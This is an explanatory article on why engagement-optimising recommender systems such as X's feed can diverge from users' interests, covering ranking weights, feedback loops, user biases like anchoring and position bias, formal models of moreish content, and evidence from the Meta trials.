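# Why recommender systems diverge from human interests: theories of feedback loops, user biases and adaptive learning

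## What does it mean to say that a recommender system is misaligned?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts, videos, songs or products. Platforms use these systems because they hold far more items than anyone could look at. In 2023 Twitter (now X) said its software cut roughly 500 million new posts a day down to the handful shown to a user, and did this about five billion times a day. Modern systems mostly choose items by predicting engagement, which is behaviour the platform can record, such as clicks, likes, shares, watch time and session length.

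Critics call recommender systems misaligned, meaning that there is a systematic gap between what the systems optimise and the human interests they ought to serve. Applying this definition requires specifying both what a system optimises and which interests it should serve. If a platform publishes its code, anyone can read part of what its feed optimises, but no one can determine from the code which interests count or who should judge them.

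### From candidates to a ranked feed

X is the natural case to look at. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) describes it as the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code, but also reports researchers' complaints that the early 2026 release left out much of what they needed. X has since added to the code.

When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. The notes to X's May 2026 code (X, 2026) describe two main sources. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything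 from blocked or muted accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the visible feed to its inputs, puts the pool at about 1,700 posts.

The ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in each of several ways. X's May 2026 list has fifteen possible responses. Most are ones the platform welcomes, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching, sharing, lingering or following the author, and four are rejections ("not interested", mute, block and report). The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from its Grok language model. Meta seems to be moving in the same direction. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that the company was merging language models with the recommendation systems of Facebook, Instagram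 and Threads.

The software then collapses the predictions into one number. If *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of response *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight that the platform gives to that response, the post's score is

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

with negative weights on the rejections. The model learns the probabilities from data. People at the company set the weights, and so the weights are the nearest thing in the code to a statement of what the feed is for.

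Outsiders have only sometimes been able to see the weights that a recommender system gives to different kinds of engagement. Twitter listed a set of them in a file that accompanied its 2023 code, as Bekavac and Mayer recount. In the 2025 code, all thirty ranking weights default to zero and the working values are held elsewhere, so they concluded that this release did not show which behaviour the system rewards. On 13 August 2026, X published a configuration with working weights, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and minus 234 for a report. It puts a copied link at 40 times the like, or 20. The Russian headline is easy to misread, because these weights multiply predicted probabilities,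 and people copy links far less often than they like posts. Suppose the model gives a user a 4 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 per cent chance of copying its link. The like then adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to the score, and the copied link adds the same amount, 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. According to the blogger, the code's own explanation is that rare actions carry large weights partly to make up for their rarity. The weights alone therefore don't show how much a platform values each action.

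The system ranks posts mostly by score, with some adjustments. In the August code, according to the same source, a second post from one author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent, and later posts never keep less than 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent. The system selects fifty posts and shows about 35 of them after a final check for spam, violence and similar content.

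The software then records what the user does, even if they only scroll on. This record can affect later recommendations in two ways. It joins the user's engagement history, which the model takes as input for later requests, so a feed can shift within minutes while the model stays the same. It can also become training data. X's notes of May 2026 describe how a trained model serves a feed, but the clearest published account of retraining is still Twitter's from 2023. It describes a ranking network of about 48 million parameters, which the company trained continuously on users' interactions to increase likes, retweets and replies.

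Outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs, as Bekavac and Mayer point out. Platforms also adjust the weights frequently, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on Twitter's 2023 formula. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023, but ten times in August 2026. The general design has changed less. In 2023, 2025 and 2026, the system predicted several responses and ranked posts by a score built from those predictions.

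### The same two posts in two orders

This example uses invented numbers for two posts and one user. Suppose the platform can predict the user's clicks and shares, and also whether she would say yes if asked later, "Was this worth your time?"

| Post | Click | Share | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 1, 5, 0 | Score with weights 1, 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a politician losing his temper | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
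| Guide to the new bus timetable | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.02 |

With no weight on the survey answer, the clip scores much higher than the guide. With a weight of 2, the guide scores higher, and the two tie at a weight of about 0.93. Only the weight changes between the two rankings. The user, the posts and the six predictions stay the same, and all six predictions could be perfectly accurate in both cases.

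The clip leads the guide on both clicks and shares, so no positive weights on those two responses would put the guide first; that would require a different kind of signal. None of the fifteen responses in X's May 2026 list is a direct answer to whether a post was worthwhile, though the four rejections come closest. The August code reserves a place in the feed for an occasional survey, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, but a survey changes the order of posts only if its answers enter the score.

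### Misaligned with what?

Calling the second ranking aligned assumes that the user's later verdict is the right measure, and there are other candidates. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, urges researchers to distinguish behaviour, preference and value, and adds that what a person prefers on impulse can differ from what they prefer on reflection. A slightly finer division gives five standards, and the angry clip fares differently under each: behaviour, momentary preference, reflective preference, welfare, and effects on other people.

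Revealed preference is the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Under this assumption, a feed goes wrong only when it mispredicts behaviour, as when a model predicts that 30 in 100 users will click on a clip and only five do. The remedy is more data or a better model, and a feed that predicts clicks perfectly and ranks by them has no alignment problem. Lerman rejects this view. She argues that a system that predicts engagement perfectly and then maximises it has succeeded at its task, but that if the objective is bad, better prediction may only speed up the harm.

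Momentary preference is what a user wants at the time, and users sometimes click on things they don't want even then. For example, a user might open a clip because the caption mentions a fist fight, then feel cheated two seconds later when it shows only a raised voice. In this sense, "misaligned" means roughly what people mean by clickbait. Platforms get some evidence of this mismatch from quick exits and taps on "not interested". According to X, the negative weights in its formula address it.

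Now suppose the clip is as good as she expected. She watches to the end, enjoys it, watches six more, and the next morning wishes she had gone to bed. The feed satisfied her momentary preference but not her reflective preference, the one she would hold after thinking it over. Her viewing record could look the same as that of someone with no regrets. Researchers who care about this standard therefore survey people, which is why the table has a survey column.

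Welfare is how well a user's life goes, which she may misjudge even on reflection. A teenager with an eating disorder might say, calmly and consistently, that dieting videos are worth her time. A feed based on that judgment would satisfy her considered preference and could still make her ill. Lerman cites evidence from short-form video that recommendation algorithms show more material about extreme dieting to users at risk of such disorders, but concedes that researchers still dispute how far social media causes mental illness in general. Using welfare as the standard also requires someone other than the user to decide what is good for her, and a platform is an odd choice for that role.

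All four leave out people other than the user. The viewer might enjoy the clip, stand by her choice and come to no harm, while the clip adds to contempt for the politician's voters, some of whom never open the app. Much of Lerman's argument concerns this kind of harm, especially hostility between political camps. A feed could satisfy all its users and still be misaligned in this sense, and a survey about users' own time would not detect it.

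The standards can also conflict. A report from a war zone may be unpleasant to watch, worth watching on reflection, bad for the viewer's sleep and good for the country's politics. The claim that a feed is misaligned is therefore incomplete without a named standard, and two people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether the feed is misaligned. Formal models tend to obscure the choice of standard by using a single symbol for utility, meaning how much an item or a session is worth to the user, which the platform does not observe. It helps to ask whose judgement determines the utility in any such model.

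### Three mechanisms and one loop

Researchers offer three mechanisms to explain why a recommender system would diverge from human interests, and why the gap would persist once a company had noticed it. One example can illustrate all three. A man who likes gardening videos scrolls more slowly, as most people would, when footage of a car crash appears in his feed.

His slowing down is a user bias, a systematic tendency in attention, judgement or choice that makes what people do differ from what they would prefer on reflection. The term does not refer to statistical error in the algorithm. People notice bad news and threats, probably because ignoring them was once dangerous. He doesn't want to see crashes, but the software records eleven seconds of viewing, more than he gave to the video on pruning roses.

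The feedback loop starts when that record affects what he sees next. The system shows him more crashes, he slows down for some of them, and it logs more evidence about crashes. It collects less evidence about gardening because it shows him less of it. Its data now reflect its own earlier choices as well as his tastes. This can happen without any change in his tastes, and even without a model that learns. A simple chart of the most-downloaded songs creates the same kind of loop, since a high place on the chart brings more downloads.

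In adaptive learning, the algorithm continually updates from user behaviour. The model's parameters change with his clicks and those of millions of others, so the rule that picks his videos in June differs from the rule in May. He may also be learning, perhaps by noticing the crashes and starting to flick past them, or by making a point of liking every rose he sees. The model then updates on behaviour that he has adapted to the model.

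Lerman draws the circuit with four stations:

```
behaviour ───► data ───► algorithm ───► exposure
    ▲                                       │
    └───────────────────────────────────────┘
```

User biases act where exposure turns into behaviour. Adaptive learning is the step from data to algorithm. The feedback loop is the whole round trip. Laid out like this, the mechanisms look as though they should fit together easily, yet Lerman judges that the interaction of cognitive biases, feedback loops and algorithmic learning remains under-theorised. (Her own framework, "functional misalignment", gives the third place to large-scale social effects.)

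### How the algorithm learns

What happens at the "algorithm" station depends a good deal on the kind of learning involved.

Supervised learning uses labeled examples, such as a record that a user saw a post and did not like it. The algorithm adjusts its parameters to make its predictions on these examples as accurate as possible. Twitter's 2023 ranking network is an example. Such a model only makes predictions, and the weights applied to those predictions and the sorting rule determine which posts are chosen.

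A bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine, learns from the results of its own choices. It gets a reward signal only for the option it picks, so it has to balance options that have produced high rewards so far against those it has little data on. Trying the uncertain options is called exploration, and it gives up some engagement now in return for information. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's August 2026 code includes a bandit for trying out little-seen posts, which is switched off by default.

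Reinforcement learning covers problems where an action can change the situation that follows, including the state of the user. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises the total reward *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0 the system is myopic, meaning that it optimises only the next response. A plain bandit also adds up rewards over time, but on the assumption that today's recommendation doesn't change how the user will respond tomorrow. A reinforcement learner with γ above zero can score a recommendation partly by its effect on the user's later behaviour.

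## Why can maximising engagement harm users even when the platform means well?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform can make its users worse off even if its only aim is to make them happy. The harm therefore doesn't require a profit motive, though people often blame bad feeds on platforms' need to hold attention so they can sell advertising. The platform can see what users do but has little or no data on what the time was worth to them, so it relies on revealed preference and treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users. The paper compares it to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest may have wanted more or may have been hoping the host would put the bowl out of reach.

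### Two decision-makers in one user

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 reacts on impulse to the item she has just seen, while System 2 reflects and looks ahead. The authors count System 2's preferences as the user's real ones, so utility here means worth by her own reflective judgement. (Some critics deny that the reflective self has this authority.)

The user sees items one at a time, and four numbers govern what happens:

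- *v* is the average value of an item while she still has a considered interest in the feed.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her considered interest continues. The authors call this the content's span.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to System 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. The authors call this moreishness.

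A session has two phases. In the first, she still has a considered interest. She sees one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1−*q*) items on average. Each gives her *v* but costs her *W*. (If visiting was worthwhile at the start, it stays worthwhile throughout this phase, because her prospects look the same after every item.)

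The second phase begins when her interest runs out. Further items are now worth nothing to her and still cost *W* each. She leaves at the first item that fails to appeal to System 1, so she sees one extra item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, or *p*/(1−*p*) on average. Adding the phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

expected utility = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

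System 2 can also work this out in advance. If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

| *q* | *p* | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
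| 0.9 | above 5/6 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Two rows in the table have a session length of 14. A platform that starts from the top row can reach 14 by making its content more moreish, which cuts the user's utility from 5 to 1, or by giving her more content she wants to see, which raises her utility to 7. In an A/B test, where the platform shows two versions of the feed to different groups, average session length would rise by 40 per cent either way.

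The full distribution of session lengths would distinguish these two cases, but it doesn't solve the general problem, because swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the distribution unchanged. With *v* = 3, for example, a feed with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8 gives a utility of 16. Swapping the two values lowers the utility to 1, but sessions still average 14 items.

### Quitting without warning

As moreishness rises in the table, the user's sessions get steadily longer until she abruptly stops visiting, so the platform's figures for her look best just before she leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the user as going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

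The authors prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as a visit is worth anything to her, the platform can make the feed slightly more moreish and keep her a little longer without losing her. A well-meaning platform that maximises session length this way therefore removes the whole benefit of the visit.

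In a real population, people would quit at different points because the value of their time elsewhere, *W*, varies. With *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.5, a user collects 15 units of value per session however long she stays, so she visits only if *W* times the session length is less than 15. Suppose one user has *W* = 1 and another has *W* = 1.2. At *p* = 0.5, both visit and view 11 items each. At *p* = 0.8, the user with *W* = 1.2 stops visiting and the other views 14 items. Average session length among active users rises from 11 items to 14, but total viewing falls from 22 items to 14. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms track how many people visit as well as how long they stay. This would show that one user had left, but not that the other's utility had fallen from 4 to 1.

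Surveys could reveal that loss. If users say they want to see ten items but see fourteen, the gap of four implies that *p* is 0.8. Asking people after a session how satisfied they were can mislead, however, unless the platform compares different versions of the feed. Under the paper's formula, when *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, sessions of 10 items have an average utility of about −0.3 and sessions of 30 items about 4.4. The longest sessions mostly come from people who had a lasting interest. An analyst who saw this pattern might conclude that the platform should lengthen sessions, even though the rise in moreishness that lengthened them took away most of the users' benefit.

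### Which changes can the platform make?

A platform can't set *p*, *q* and *v* directly. It changes features it can observe, such as the mix of topics, and each change affects all three hidden numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its content manifold. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions. Whether engagement is a good guide depends on the shape of this set, and they give three examples.

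When the platform can improve quality, *p* stays at zero while *q* and *v* rise together. Raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.92 and *v* from 1.5 to 1.52 lengthens the session from 10 items to 12.5 and raises utility from 5 to 6.5. A well-meaning platform should then maximise engagement. When the platform can change only moreishness, the result is the decline shown in the table.

The third example mixes the two, since content that grabs people is often also content they enjoy. Suppose value rises with moreishness, with *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, and *q* remains 0.9.

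| *p* | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4.2 |
| about 0.9 | about 18.6 | 0 |

Engagement and utility rise together up to *p* = 0.5. Beyond that, engagement keeps rising while utility falls, and the longest sessions again leave the user with nothing. A platform could survey users early on and correctly find that longer sessions went with happier users, but it would go wrong if it kept relying on that result. The example also counts against removing everything that appeals to impulse, because the user is better off at *p* = 0.5 than at zero.

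The authors then prove that whenever the most engaging feed differs from the best one, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can occur without any impulse. Suppose that a short set of repair videos has *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.75, a padded set has *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and neither is moreish. The viewer watches 4 videos from the short set and gets a utility of 8, or watches 10 from the padded set and gets a utility of 5. A platform that maximises session length will choose the padded set.

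Maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Such content is called salad, as opposed to junk food, and the user's loss from maximising engagement on it is bounded. If *p* never exceeds 0.05, every item's average value lies within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best feed would hold the user for ten items, then the most engaging feed lowers the user's utility by at most about 0.5, from around 5. The theory therefore doesn't imply that maximising engagement always does serious harm, and whether a given platform serves salad or junk food is an empirical question.

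Design features also change a feed's position in this space. Autoplay raises moreishness by giving System 2 fewer chances to intervene, while suggested breaks lower it. Suppose a platform with *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8 and *v* = 1.5 replaces one item in twenty with a break that gives no pleasure, doesn't tempt the user to continue and uses up none of her interest. Sessions shorten slightly, from 14 to about 13.7 items, and her utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. In a feed with no moreishness, the same breaks would only get in the way, lowering her utility from 5 to about 4.5.

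The number of thumbnails on a screen also affects how often users click impulsively. If each thumbnail has an independent 20 per cent chance of triggering an impulsive click, a screen with five has a 67 per cent chance of triggering one. But more thumbnails also give System 2 better options. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a platform that sets the number to maximise engagement tends to show more options than is best for the user, though they also construct a case in which it shows too few.

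### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that content is independent and identically distributed. Every item comes from the same pool whatever the user did with the last one, so watching one celebrity clip doesn't make another more likely. The authors defend this as reasonable when sessions are short compared with the stock of content. They also assume that the platform doesn't update the content dynamically, but chooses the feed with the longest sessions from a fixed set of options. The model thus isolates user bias and leaves out the feedback loop and the continual retraining described earlier.

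The model's user doesn't change either. She forms no habits, and heavy use one week doesn't affect what she enjoys the next, whereas in economists' models of addiction past consumption alters later utility. She also predicts accurately how much utility a visit will give her, and without this her utility could fall below zero. If she underestimated how long she would stay, she could keep visiting even though it left her worse off, so the model may understate the harm to people who misjudge themselves.

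The model also leaves out content creators. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) adds creators who can use "gaming tricks" to raise engagement. When all users are alike and the content has a positive baseline utility, ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than recommending at random. With two types of user, either method can be better for users.

### What a click doesn't record

Engagement can be a poor guide even for users with no inner conflict. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model people who always pick the best option in front of them. On each visit the platform shows two items, and the user chooses one of them or leaves both. Popular items have the same base value for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction *f* of users, namely (1−*f*)/*f*, and −1 to everyone else, which averages out at zero. Each item's appeal also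 varies at random around its base value. If the two items on the screen have base values *a* and *b*, then

chance of engagement = (eᵃ + eᵇ)/(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

expected utility = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose that popular items have a base value of 1 and that one user in a hundred is a niche enthusiast. Two popular items engage any user about 84 per cent of the time and give a utility of about 1.9. If the platform swaps one of them for a niche item, engagement drops to about 76 per cent for most people. For the enthusiast, it rises to nearly 100 per cent, and her utility rises to about 99. This gain hardly shows in the platform's engagement figures, because a click on her favourite item counts the same as any other click.

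Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. How rare they must be depends on how far ahead the platform looks. They compare this policy with one that starts every user on one popular and one niche item, and switches to popular items alone once the user's choices suggest that she isn't an enthusiast. The exploring policy identifies about 91 per cent of non-enthusiasts from the first screen, so it loses little engagement. They report the following changes, relative to showing only popular items, when enthusiasts are vanishingly rare. The discount factor, written γ earlier, is the weight on later rewards.

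| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that looks far enough ahead can thus raise average utility by about half while losing almost no engagement, without measuring utility. However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that the rarer enthusiasts are, the more each of them values niche items, so that as a group they always add about 1 to average utility. Enthusiasts get all of the gain, and everyone else loses a little. Simulations with other distributions of taste and a simpler exploring policy, which starts with no information about those tastes, also showed large gains in utility for small losses in engagement when enthusiasts were rare enough. The paper leaves users who tire of content, or whose preferences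 change or conflict, to later work.

### Mistake or profit?

Kleinberg and colleagues don't deny that profit matters, but they argue that a problem would remain without it, because even an altruist who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would have only users' behaviour to go on and would end up favouring engagement. The rival explanation is that platforms know users are losing out and accept this for revenue. Both explanations predict a feed that maximises engagement, so we can't tell from the feed which is correct.

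The profit explanation also assumes that revenue follows engagement, which isn't guaranteed. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) points out that several earlier models assume this link, and offers one in which revenue and engagement can conflict. Mark Zuckerberg made a related point in a Los Angeles courtroom in February 2026, according to WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). He called it a misconception that more time on Meta's apps is always better for its profits regardless of harm to users, and asked why people who felt they were having a bad experience would keep using them. The two-system model suggests an answer, since at *p* = 0.8 the user still comes back despite getting a fifth of what she would get at *p* = 0. The threat of quitting stops a platform from making visits worse than nothing,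 but does very little to keep them any better than that.

We could tell the explanations apart by looking at how a company responds to good evidence that a change would help users. A company that had merely misread its users would make the change even if engagement fell. One that was trading user welfare for revenue would make improvements that cost it little, such as the exploration that Besbes and colleagues describe, and refuse those that cost it a lot. Comparing business models would help too. A non-profit service that tuned its feed by session length should show the same fault if the cause is a mistaken view of users, and a much smaller one if the cause is advertising.

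Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder comes close to such a test. When Instagram introduced it in 2021, users had to switch it on, and at one point only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified in August 2026 that his team had argued for switching it on automatically for younger teenagers but didn't get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). He was referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products. Meta made the reminder the default for teenagers in late 2024, after a group of states sued it in 2023.

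In a similar, earlier episode, Facebook employees proposed a 2018 audit of features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which they suspected of promoting "frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors". Duffy (2026), in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show*, reports that a related document listed a loss of engagement among the possible trade-offs, and that the company never did the audit. Meta says it did other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and default safety settings for teenagers.

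These accounts support the profit explanation, at least for the break reminder, but don't prove it. Volichenko was a witness for the states suing Meta, and NDTV Profit's *Ex-Meta Staffer Says 99% Of Teens Shunned Early Safety Tool* reports that he conceded under cross-examination that the reminder wouldn't suit every teenager. Meta then settled the case for $17 billion without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta’s $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026), so the jury never gave a verdict.

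A manager who sincerely believed that time spent measures value to users would also have refused the change, because she would have seen the drop in viewing as a loss to them. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle (2026) report in *Takeaways* that Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury Instagram had dropped its goals for time spent in favour of "utility and value". The plaintiff's lawyer responded with a 2022 document that projected a rise in average daily use from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said these milestones were expectations rather than goals. Showing that the company knowingly put engagement ahead of users' interests would require evidence that the decision-makers believed the reminder would help users and rejected it anyway. The 2018 proposal shows that some of the company's researchers doubted that more use meant more value, but not that its executives agreed.

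The take-up figures don't settle the matter either, because each reflects the default setting at least as much as what teenagers want. Someone who believes in revealed preference would infer from the 1.8 per cent that teenagers don't want breaks. Meta said in 2025 that 97 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on their accounts. That seems to imply the opposite, but anyone under 16 needs a parent's consent to switch the restrictions off.

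## How do user biases enter the data, and can a system tell them from preferences?

Besides preferences and defaults, the order of a list, the star rating beside a title, a belief someone formed months ago and the name on a post can all affect what people do online. A recommender system records the behaviour but not the reason for it, so a platform that wants to know what its users prefer has to infer it from what they do.

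### Position bias

People usually read a list from the top and stop once they find something good enough, so an item gets more clicks in first place than it would in fifth. *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (Schedl, Lesota and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people voted for science stories from a list. Stories at the top and bottom got extra votes, and the advantage was much larger at the top.

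Software can correct for this if it knows how likely people are to look at each position, because

chance of a click = chance of looking × chance of clicking after looking

Suppose 90 per cent of users look at the first song in a list and 30 per cent look at the fifth. If 18 per cent of all users click on the first and 12 per cent click on the fifth, the first song seems more popular. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who looked gives 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 for the first song and 0.12/0.3 = 0.4 for the fifth, so a look at the fifth song is twice as likely to lead to a click.

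A platform can't tell from clicks alone that 90 per cent of users looked at the first song and 30 per cent at the second. If 90 per cent had looked at both, the same clicks would mean that the first song really was better. The platform can get the missing information by swapping the two songs for some users. If position caused the difference, the click rate of the song that moves up will rise from 12 to 36 per cent, and that of the song that moves down will fall from 18 to 6. If it didn't, both rates will stay the same. Search companies also got such information from eye-tracking studies, which Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) credit in *The Inversion Problem* with leading to better ranking algorithms.

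### Anchoring on displayed ratings

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to move towards a number the person has just seen. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review experiments, many of them their own, in which researchers raised or lowered a system's predicted rating before showing it to participants, who then rated the item themselves. On a five-star scale, each star added to the prediction raised the average rating by about 0.35 stars.

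The effect appeared with films, television shows, songs and jokes. It also appeared when people had watched the show minutes earlier, so poor memory can't fully explain it. Careless answering can't fully explain it either, because the effect extended to spending. In one set of experiments, participants sampled songs and then named a price for each, up to 99 cents. An extra star in the displayed prediction raised what they would pay by almost 20 per cent.

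This affects the training data because platforms treat ratings as the truth and check their predictions against them. Suppose a system predicts four stars for a show that a viewer would have given three. If the average effect applies to her, she gives it 3.35. The system's measured error is then 0.65 stars, although its real error was a full star. It looks more accurate than it is, and it retrains on a rating that its own prediction influenced.

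Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying a predicted rating. None removed the bias, though it was smaller with graphical displays than with numbers. A list of top recommendations without ratings had no discernible effect on what people said afterwards. Showing the average scores of other customers had about the same effect as showing predicted scores. These results suggest that anchoring is mainly a problem for shops and film sites that show either kind of score. The bias may arise because people trust the system and treat its prediction as evidence about their own taste. That would make the shift in their ratings more reasonable, but those ratings still wouldn't be an independent check on the prediction.

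### Confirmation bias

People tend to discount evidence against what they already believe. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people learning by trial and error adjusted their beliefs more after good outcomes than after bad ones. It uses this finding to model a user who misperceives disappointments.

Suppose a woman with back pain expects stretching videos to help her 80 per cent of the time, and today's video does nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, she expected 0.8 and got 0. In the model, a parameter γ (not the earlier discount factor) sets how strongly her expectation affects her perception of the outcome. With γ = 0.5, on average she perceives the outcome as at least 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

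The model adds a stronger condition for people who are nearly certain. If each video either works or fails, then

chance that she registers a failure ≤ *C* × (1 − expected success rate)ᵖ, with *p* greater than 1

With *C* = 1 and *p* = 2, she registers at most 25 per cent of failures when she expects a 50 per cent success rate, and at most 1 per cent when she expects 90 per cent. Each failure she counts as a success raises her expectation, which makes the next failure harder to notice.

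Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can get stuck forever on an option worse than another available to her, which they call a confirmation trap. The trap isn't certain, but its probability is above zero if her starting beliefs give the alternatives little chance of being near-perfect. As her confidence grows, her chance of registering a failure shrinks so quickly that she may never register one, however many occur.

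The paper also reports simulations with four options that succeeded 50, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. After 1,000 choices, the gap between what users got and what the best option would have given them was 17 times as large for biased users as for unbiased ones. The simulated users were biased by design, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real people get trapped. A platform that saw only a trapped user's choices would mistake her for a devoted fan of stretching videos.

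### Favouring one's own group

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) separates the prejudice people would show if they chose carefully from the extra prejudice they show when they choose automatically. In a laboratory experiment, participants picked films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name suggesting that they belonged to the participant's own group or to another, and randomly made some participants hurry.

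People favoured films recommended by members of their own group, and did so more strongly when rushed. A recommender algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased against the other group than one trained on the unrushed choices. The names of the people recommending films didn't matter in the unrushed choices. The researchers argue that names would have mattered there too if people had been using them as a clue to shared tastes.

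Their model gives the chance that a user clicks on a post worth *u* to her. For a post from her own group it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). For a post from another group, she acts as though the post were worth only *u*(1 − *b*), and *b* is larger when she chooses quickly. Suppose *u* = 1, with *b* = 0.2 for slow choices and 0.6 for fast ones. She clicks on 73 per cent of her own group's posts, and on 69 per cent of equally good posts from the other group if she takes her time. If she scrolls quickly, the second figure drops to 60 per cent. (The formula makes sense only for posts she likes. When *u* is negative, the same *b* makes her more likely to click on the other group's posts.)

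An algorithm trained on such clicks can be more biased than the clicks themselves. It ranks posts by the average clicks of similar posts, and averaging removes much of the random variation that hides a small bias. Suppose that own-group posts get one percentage point more clicks on average. Features in the algorithm's data, such as topic and length, move a post's click rate by a standard deviation of one point, and features missing from the data move it by five. If all this variation follows a bell curve, a random own-group post gets more clicks than a random post from the other group about 55 per cent of the time. The algorithm ranks the own-group post higher about 76 per cent of the time, because it uses only the averages. A study of Facebook found a pattern consistent with this theory. It detected own-group bias in the news feed, which people scroll through fairly automatically, but none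 in the friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully.

People may also respond more often to their own group's posts without liking them more. Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, study a platform that aims for its users' utility but learns about a post only when someone reacts to it. They compare learning algorithms that all do nearly as well over time as always showing the best post. When a post draws reactions more often, some of these algorithms show it more, some less, and some about as often as before. The same user bias could therefore lead one platform to show too much own-group content and another too little.

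### Biases that might help

Schedl and colleagues argue that a system could serve people better by accounting for some biases rather than treating every bias as a defect. Their evidence is preliminary, and much of it shows only that the biases exist.

One study examines the feature-positive effect, the tendency to notice what is present more readily than what is absent. The researchers took job advertisements that a matching model had wrongly judged unsuitable for particular applicants. They replaced the adjectives with ones found only in advertisements for which the model performed well. The match score rose in 52 per cent of cases, and 12.9 per cent became correct matches. This is a practical improvement, but it comes from a quirk of the model, and the study doesn't show that the quirk originates with human readers.

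In a survey about music, 48 of 88 people who made and played playlists said they played their own more often than other people's, while 18 said the opposite. Schedl and colleagues read this as the "Ikea effect", in which people value things more because they put work into them. But people may also play their own playlists more because they fill them with songs they already like.

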